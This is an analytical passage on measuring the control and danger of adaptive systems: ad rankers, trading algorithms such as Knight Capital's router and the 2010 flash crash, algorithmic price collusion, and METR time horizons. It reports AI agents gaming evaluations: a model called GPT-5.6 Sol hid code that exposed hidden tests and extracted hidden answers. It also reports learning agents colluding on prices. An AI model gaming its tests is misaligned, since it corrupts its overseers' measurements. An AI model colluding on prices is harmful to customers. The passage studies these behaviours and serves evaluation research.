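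Retraining on people's reactions changes the model itself. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes a large model for ads on Weixin, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. The system updates its parameters whenever a user's reaction to an ad arrives. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) reports that Google's ad models also train continuously, because users' preferences and advertisers' stocks of ads change quickly. Google's system can process several years of old data in a few days, but it can take in new data only as fast as people produce it. More hardware would therefore speed up learning from old data much more than this feedback loop.

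The records used for retraining also depend on the ranker's earlier choices. Xiong and colleagues trained each of their experimental models on 30 billion examples sampled from live traffic, which contains reactions only to ads that the system showed. If a ranker wrongly predicts that nobody will like a new ad, it may show the ad so rarely that it gets little evidence to correct the mistake. Meta says that information about an ad's content helps with new ads, presumably because the model can learn from reactions to similar ads.

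The slowest feedback loop involves lasting changes in people. Users might develop a taste for a product or learn to ignore a whole style of advertising. Advertisers also adapt, partly through their own bidding programs. Meta reports that more than a million advertisers used its generative tools to make more than 15 million ads in one month, so the ranker's choices may influence which ads are available for it to rank later. Restoring an old version of the model would undo the effects of retraining but not any lasting changes in users or advertisers.

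Even a complete scoring formula doesn't reveal these effects. When Twitter (now X) published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that a higher score affects reach through a complicated loop between users and the algorithm. The boost for paying subscribers might have less than doubled a tweet's reach or more than quadrupled it, depending on the user and the tweet, and only the company could run the experiments to find out.

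### What information adds to control

Closing the loop helps because it gives a controller information, so the amount of information might seem a good measure of how much control a system has. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much it can help. They measure control by the reduction in entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a system's state. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that certainly shows heads has none. Their theorem is that each bit of information a controller has about a system can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what open-loop control could remove:

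$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller, which may depend on what it observed. I(X;C) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other.

The proof treats a controller that has taken its reading as an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty. The reading reduces the uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C) on average, and the action can then remove at most the open-loop maximum. Someone who doesn't know the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. The total reduction is therefore at most I(X;C) plus the open-loop maximum.

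Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that has two equally likely states and a controller that can only swap them or leave them alone. A coin under a cup works the same way. If the controller can't see the coin, heads and tails remain equally likely whether or not it flips the coin, so it removes 0 bits of entropy. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the coin only when tails is showing, so the coin always ends up heads and the controller removes 1 bit.

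A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives a result in between. If the controller follows the sensor, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The sensor also provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information, so the theorem shows that no controller with this sensor and these two actions can do better.

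Information can also be useless. Suppose the coin starts out heads 90% of the time and the sensor is still wrong 10% of the time. The sensor now provides about 0.21 bits of information. But when it reads tails, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so flipping it doesn't help. If the controller follows the sensor, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, the same as if the controller had done nothing, so it removes no entropy.

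In a longer treatment of the theorem, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop term as the most entropy that any single action could remove from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. An example with four equally likely states shows why this matters. One action moves states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The other moves 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Either action alone reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows only whether the state is in the first pair or the second has one bit of information. It can always choose the action that leads to state 1, and so removes all 2 bits.

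One bit of information has thus improved the result by 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because if the state were known to be 1 or 2, the first action alone would remove one bit, and the bit from the sensor brings the total to two. Without the maximum over starting distributions, the formula would incorrectly give 1.5 bits.

Some systems need constant observation just to keep uncertainty about their state from growing. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow over time. If every available action adds at least 1 bit of uncertainty at each step, a controller has to gain at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the entropy from rising. A ranker's continuous retraining may partly serve a similar purpose, since people's interests change even when the ranker does nothing. A large flow of data into a system could therefore mean either that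 it is taking control of its surroundings or that it is barely keeping up with changes in them.

The theorem bounds entropy, not harm. A controller that always leaves the coin tails also removes 1 bit, even if tails sets off a bomb. Touchette and Lloyd say that reducing entropy is necessary for control but isn't all there is to it. An ad ranker can even increase entropy by doing its job well. If someone clicks on 1% of ads, their response to each ad has about 0.08 bits of entropy. If the ranker finds better ads and the rate rises to 2%, a large success by its own objective, the entropy rises to about 0.14 bits.

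### Observed bits and bits of optimization

In *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, John Wentworth asked the same question about optimization and conjectured that observing n bits allows at most n extra bits of optimization. In his setup, someone gives a system a random goal, and the system acts on that goal and whatever it can observe. He measures optimization by how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome when the system uses the best available strategy, rather than by the improbability measure.

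The coin fits this definition well. A system that can't see the coin can't make it show the requested side more than half the time, so the result carries no information about the request and the system performs 0 bits of optimization. If the system can see the coin, it always produces the requested side and performs 1 bit of optimization. Observing one bit therefore adds one bit of optimization, which is consistent with the conjecture.

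Wentworth then found that the conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits but transmits a message only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A sender who has observed the password can use the whole channel, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization.

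This doesn't contradict the theorem about entropy, because the theorem's open-loop term allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is already known. Suppose the password guards a memory filled with a million random bits. If the password were known in advance, a controller with no sensor could wipe the memory, removing a million bits of entropy. The theorem's limit is therefore at least a million bits, even before adding the information from any sensor. The gain looks so large because Wentworth's question compares the observer with a sender who doesn't know the password.

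A follow-up post, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, concludes that a single observed bit can add arbitrarily many bits of optimization, but only if the world is already set up to allow it. Computer systems are often set up this way, since passwords and keys give great power to anybody who knows a short string. An agent that reads a password may be able to take over an account. An ad slot offers much less leverage, since a ranker that learns another bit about a user can usually choose a slightly better ad. The same amount of information can therefore give very different amounts of control, so the number of bits a system observes can't be used to rank systems by danger.

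### The same ranker, frozen and retrained

A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. An ad ranker's predictions usually are, because they determine which ads people see. When a system's outputs change the data it receives, the change is an auto-induced distributional shift.

Suppose people click on 2% of the ads for some hobby when they rarely see such ads. A ranker learns this rate and correctly predicts 2%. It then shows more of the ads the higher its prediction, and people become more interested as the hobby becomes familiar. If θ is the predicted rate, the actual rate is

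$$r(\theta) = a + b\,\theta$$

with a = 2% and b = 0.5. One company freezes the ranker at launch, and another retrains it after each round, setting the next prediction equal to the last actual rate.

| Round | Frozen: predicted | Frozen: actual | Retrained: predicted | Retrained: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.75% |
| Eventually | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

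The two rankers had the same parameters and accuracy at launch, and picking the best ads would have given them the same number of bits of optimization. The frozen ranker raises the click rate from 2% to 3% and no further. The retrained ranker raises it to 4%, where its prediction is exactly right because it has changed people's behaviour to match.

Measuring accuracy again after launch gives a misleading comparison. Each ranker predicts the same rate for everyone, so before launch both have a normalized entropy of 1. Eventually the frozen ranker scores about 1.016, since it predicts 2% when the rate is 3%, while the retrained ranker scores 1. Retraining thus looks like a 1.6% improvement, many times the smallest difference that Meta's engineers count as significant, even though the retrained ranker has had twice as large an effect on people.

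The outcome depends on how people respond. If familiarity bores them, so that b is −0.5, the retrained prediction swings from 2% to 1%, then to 1.5% and 1.25%, and settles at 1.33%. If b is 1.2, retraining raises the rate from 2% to 4.4%, then 7.3%, then 10.7%, until people run out of time or interest. The model has a threshold at b = 1, above which the rate keeps rising. But b depends on how strongly the platform acts on a prediction and how strongly people react to what they see. The ranker's accuracy at launch is the same in every case, so nobody can use it to determine which side of the threshold a deployment is on.

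Accuracy can also improve because people become easier to predict. If every user clicks on half of all political posts, no ranker can predict individual clicks, and the best possible normalized entropy is 1. If half the users then start clicking on 90% of these posts and the other half on 10%, the overall rate is still 50%, but a ranker that can identify each user's group can reach 0.47. The ranker may have learned very little, and most of the improvement comes from the division among its users.

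This gives a system that aims for accurate predictions a possible incentive to change people. Whether it does so depends on how its developers train and select it. Ordinary training fits a model to past clicks without accounting for how its predictions will affect later ones. If a company instead keeps whichever of several rankers is most accurate after months of live use, it may select one that makes its users more predictable, even though no one wanted that. The example shows the incentive but is not evidence that existing rankers manipulate anyone.

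We need a baseline to decide whether such a change is harmful, much as we do to count bits. People's interests change anyway, and someone who takes up a hobby after seeing an ad may be glad of it. The baseline could be what people would have come to want if the platform had shown posts in chronological order, or what they would have wanted without the platform at all. The same ranker could look harmful against one baseline and harmless against the other.

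### Measured effects on people

Companies test new rankers by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the results, which is called an A/B test. In several large tests, Xiong and colleagues found that their new system reduced normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.25% and increased conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%. They estimate this is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A tiny change in measured accuracy can therefore accompany a sizeable change in what people do.

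That doesn't establish how much behaviour generally changes with a given gain in accuracy. Gains may not even carry over fully from one part of a system to another. When Xiong and colleagues improved the large model that summarizes users' histories by 0.14%, the accuracy of the final ranking improved by only 0.07%. *LFM4Ads* reports that Tencent's model raised the value of goods sold by between 0.42% and 2.53% in tests, depending on the product and on which part of the system used the model.

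Other figures are weaker evidence. Meta says advertisers who turned on one of its AI targeting features saw a 22% increase in return on ad spending. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, some of the increase could be due to differences between advertisers who turn the feature on and those who don't, or to other changes made at the same time.

These results on purchases and revenue are evidence that ranking affects what people buy, but they don't measure whether it changes what people want. In the hobby example, an A/B test would find a higher click rate whether people had acquired a lasting interest or were only reacting to more frequent ads. To tell these apart, a company could give two groups different rankers for several months and then switch both to the same one. If the groups still clicked at different rates after the switch, the ranker had probably changed people's interests;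 otherwise, the earlier difference came from the ads they were seeing at the time.

Feedback can also distort the A/B test. If one model learns from both groups, a change that begins in one group affects what the other sees, and the measured difference may be smaller than the true effect. Advertisers' budgets can make the measured difference too large, because money the new ranker spends on its own group is no longer available for the comparison group. Part of a measured gain may therefore be sales taken from the comparison group.

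## Trading and pricing algorithms that adapt to one another

A trading program gets much of its feedback from other programs, which may react within milliseconds, while an ad ranker gets its feedback mainly from people, whose tastes change slowly. Adaptivity, the capacity to change strategy during operation when conditions change or others resist, is therefore important in trading. But a program that doesn't adapt can still do a lot of damage in a market.

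### Knight Capital's order router

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made an error that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the error in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The SEC found that the fault lay in a program called SMARS, which split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges.

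SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which had once used a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight's technicians began installing new code on eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. One technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work.

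When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

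Power Peg didn't forecast prices, learn or search for better orders. A router that was better at its job of filling 212 orders would have stopped almost at once. The harm required speed, access to the market and a firm with enough capital to pay for the trades, but very little optimization.

This was a bug, so it is arguably poor evidence about what strong optimizers do. It is better evidence against the claim that any system below some level of optimization is safe, at least if a $460 million loss counts as severe. The loss was far from catastrophic for anyone outside the firm, and some other traders got better prices because of the error.

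### The crash of 6 May 2010

It is much harder to assign blame for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 than for Knight's losses, which came from one faulty program. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint staff report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly.

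The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically on the Chicago exchange CME. The timeline below follows the official account, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). It adds details from CME's testimony to the US Senate (Duffy, 2010) and from a later paper with the same main title (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

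| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini starts to fall much faster |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. After a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
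| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall |

High-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and other buyers absorbed the first sales. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-mini contracts and sold shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

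The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This looks cautious, since it limits the program to a small share of the market. But volume also rises when intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the same minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells s contracts in minute t, then in the next minute it sells

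$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + m\,s_t)$$

The program's sales settle at about 10% of B with m = 1 and about 16% with m = 5. With m = 12, each contract sold leads to 1.08 more sales in the next minute, so the selling grows until something stops it. Only the other traders' behaviour differs between the three cases. This sketch ignores prices and isn't an estimate of what happened, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

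Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each trade. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini that day, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 rarely held more than 4,000 contracts. Near the bottom of the crash, investors who were reducing their positions sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, which was more than the high-frequency traders would usually hold.

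Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders had barely changed how they managed their inventories. They reduced them by about 0.5% each second, the same rate as on the previous three days. Someone looking at charts of these inventories without dates or prices couldn't have picked out the day of the crash.

The paper concludes that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. They were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. In a calm market, this speeds up small price changes that soon reverse. In a market that was already falling, it used up the few remaining buy orders. Much the same behaviour was more harmful on 6 May because of what everyone else was doing. The records are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues say that other researchers are unlikely ever to verify the results.

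### The dispute over what caused the crash

The official report emphasised the fund's sell program and the nervous state of the market. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton accepted that account but wrote that there was no single culprit. Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

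In 2015 the US government accused another suspect, the London-based trader Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they can trade. According to Hedgeweek, a court order found that his program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, but only 81 contracts traded. Before he cancelled them, the orders made up 20–29% of all the E-mini sell orders on display. In 2016 he admitted contributing to the imbalance and had to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

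Sarao's admission leaves open whether the crash would have happened without him. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 pm, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the settlement, found that order imbalances as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but they can't rule out that other programs reacted to his orders and drove slower traders away.

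Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, so a large seller in one market had to rely on that market's buyers alone. Menkveld and Yueshen give what they call suggestive evidence of such a breakdown in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*. One of the two later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

The disagreement is unlikely to end soon because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the day and analysts don't have the specifications of the programs involved. But all of these explanations depend on other traders reacting, so testing any one program alone would not have revealed the crash. This dependence is clearest for Sarao's orders, which almost never traded and so could affect prices only by influencing other people's programs or decisions.

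Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation in which the probability of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up buy and sell orders to slower traders who care about what the shares are worth. In their model, this single number tracks danger, but it describes the whole market, not any one program. If slower traders left, the risk could rise even though a program's owner had changed nothing.

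### Limits, pauses and kill switches

Safeguards can change the harm an algorithm does without changing the algorithm. At Knight, the unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the final positions, long and short together, came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Spread over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second. If the positions had grown steadily, a working limit would have stopped the faulty code in about one second. If losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost around $140,000. Real losses wouldn't have grown in exact proportion, and a strict limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading. Even so, anyone estimating the router's danger would have needed to know about this missing connection much more than about the router's ability to find good prices.

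Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses exceeded a limit, but the router had nothing similar. Staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Ninety-seven automated emails had mentioned the problem before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

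Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old Power Peg code to handle orders there too. The router was extremely weak under Armstrong's idea of measuring power against opposition, since it did nothing to resist being disconnected. The damage continued because people didn't know what to disconnect. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to take a malfunctioning system off the market.

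An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and limit the firm's total exposure. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule.

A circuit breaker acts on the market instead of on one firm. During CME's five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match them (IFM, 2011). This stopped sellers from using up the last buy orders and gave buyers time to return. CME Group reports that the E-mini rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, each followed by an auction so that buyers and sellers return together.

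The pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labelling these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they couldn't trust the prices, and come back once they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have been needed for the data to catch up.

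Pausing one market also didn't stop trading in others. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls far enough. Investors used these orders to protect themselves, but together the orders added to the selling.

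Traders can also adapt to a circuit breaker. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can lead people to sell before it arrives, which makes the halt more likely. A breaker can therefore reduce the harm once prices are collapsing but can also make a collapse more likely.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

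Loss limits and circuit breakers respond to sudden changes. They wouldn't detect programs that gradually learned to overcharge customers, because the high prices could be stable.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would collude. In the main experiment, two programs sold competing products in a simulated market and set prices simultaneously in each round. Customers moved gradually toward the cheaper product, and some bought nothing. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

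Both programs used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of how valuable it would be to charge price p after seeing last round's prices, s. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 possible pairs of previous prices and so 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, a program updated one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

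Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs often tried random prices at first, then did so less and less.

The researchers measured the result with a profit index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

The index divides the pricing programs' average profit above the competitive level by the extra profit they would earn by acting as a single monopoly. It is 0% under ordinary competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. With two sellers, it was usually between 70% and 90% across the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. In a representative case, it was about 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

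A high index isn't enough to show collusion, which in economics usually means that sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Programs could also overcharge because they hadn't learned to compete. To tell the difference, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over several rounds. In most cases, the punishment made the initial cut unprofitable.

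### Why the reply to a price cut matters

In the main experiment, each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. When both sellers charge 1.92, each earns 0.337 a round and the profit index is 100%.

Suppose one seller now cuts its price to 1.66, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.92, and earns 0.412 in that round. If the other seller's program always charges 1.92, the cut remains profitable. If that program instead responds by charging the competitive price for one round, the first seller earns only 0.223 in the second round. With future profit weighted at 0.95, the first seller's total over the two rounds is 0.62, compared with 0.66 if it had left its price alone.

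The two possible rivals had the same price and the same profit index before the cut. A competitor who wants more customers can bring prices down against the fixed program but has a reason not to try against the adaptive one. Observing the usual prices for longer wouldn't reveal the difference, because the punishment appears only after somebody cuts a price. An investigator would need to find a past price cut or test how the program responds to one.

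The response also depends on the rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pricing programs together, then tested them against rivals they had not trained with. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to competitive levels. The programs had adapted to their training partners' particular behavior, so a high profit index from training could greatly overstate the harm they would do elsewhere. However, the researchers also found that limiting the strategies available to the programs could make collusion more robust.

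Training time is another serious objection. The programs in the Calvano experiments typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and at one a minute they would take nearly a year. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face unfamiliar rivals. Real sellers also deal with changing costs, new competitors and customers who notice high prices.

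Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it, and the rise took about a year to begin. The delay would make sense if the programs were learning to avoid competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and they couldn't see how it set prices.

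### Language models and learning traders

Language models can skip most of the training that earlier pricing algorithms needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one in the Calvano experiments. The agents received recent prices and profits, and wrote notes for themselves to use in later rounds. They reached prices well above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds.

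The wording of the instructions changed the results considerably. Both versions told the agents to pursue long-run profit, but one added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. Agents given this reminder charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Both groups used the same model, so nobody could have predicted from a measure of GPT-4's general ability which agents would overcharge more. The agents' notes suggested that fear of a price war helped keep prices high.

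The simulation is still unrealistic, since its market was small and much more stable than most real ones. The objection about training time is weaker, because 300 rounds is less than a year of daily price changes. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the exact prices matter less than the finding that a general-purpose model could do this without special training.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two quite different ways to reach a similar result in financial markets. In their simulations, a few traders know something about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Trading heavily moves the price toward the asset's true value and leaves less profit for everyone. The programs learned to trade less, so they earned more than they would have under competition and prices became less informative.

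When others did little random trading, a program could detect from the price that a rival had become more aggressive, and it punished the rival by trading more itself. Heavy random trading made this impossible, but profits stayed high. After some aggressive trades lost money through bad luck, the programs avoided such trades and never learned that they were good on average. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

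Both mechanisms raise profits above the competitive level, but they call for different remedies. Better learning might remove the second, because the programs would learn that aggressive trading is profitable, but it could leave the first intact or make its punishments more effective. So a more capable program could be less harmful in one market and more harmful in another, even if the two programs it replaced had earned similar profits.

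### How regulators see the risk

Financial authorities have started to treat these interactions as a possible threat to stability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also raised the possibility that models could collude or manipulate markets without any person intending it. The committee didn't claim to have observed either behavior.

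When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, about 55% of the reported uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures cover everything from fraud detection to customer service, and they count each use equally, regardless of its speed or the money involved, so Knight's router would have counted as one use.

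The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in October 2025 that most of its members were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. It listed correlated behaviour across markets among the risks to watch. Monitoring that risk requires data on which firms use similar models and how those models respond to each other, and a safety test of one firm's model can't provide that data.

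## Language-model agents that reason about how they are scored

An agent built on a language model can adapt to a test, just as pricing programs adapt to their rivals. It can read the instructions, look for files that contain the answers, and plan its work to suit whatever will judge it. This is a problem for the time horizon, the best-known measure of such agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

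### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way to express AI progress in human terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it pays to do the tasks are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

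An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted probability of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

At t = h the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but it bases difficulty on AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

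The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR also counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Small, separate choices therefore don't add up to a longer horizon, whereas an ad ranker's choices did add up when counted in bits. But ad rankers and trading programs have no horizon, and no value on the Epoch index either.

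Even for language models, the time horizon covers a fairly narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent's horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of how long a fraud it could carry out.

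### How much the success rate matters

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two values determine the whole curve, with b ≈ 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
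|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The first, second and last rows are extrapolations from the formula, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Which row matters for danger depends on the setting. If an agent controls a company's payments, even a 95% success rate may be far too low. Someone trying to break into a server can run an agent many times and may need only one success. If attempts were independent, an agent given ten attempts at a 40-hour task would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

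But attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's 50% horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, falls in this range. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only with the tasks that had mixed results, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

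The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half of people fail looks easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

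Time-horizon estimates become less certain as agents begin to solve the hardest tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Finding the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% requires tasks that it mostly fails, and few were left. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

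### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Longer tasks would help with that problem, but they wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

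METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

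The way cheating is scored can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails without cheating three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Going by this task alone, the agent's horizon could be shorter than the task, equal to it or longer.

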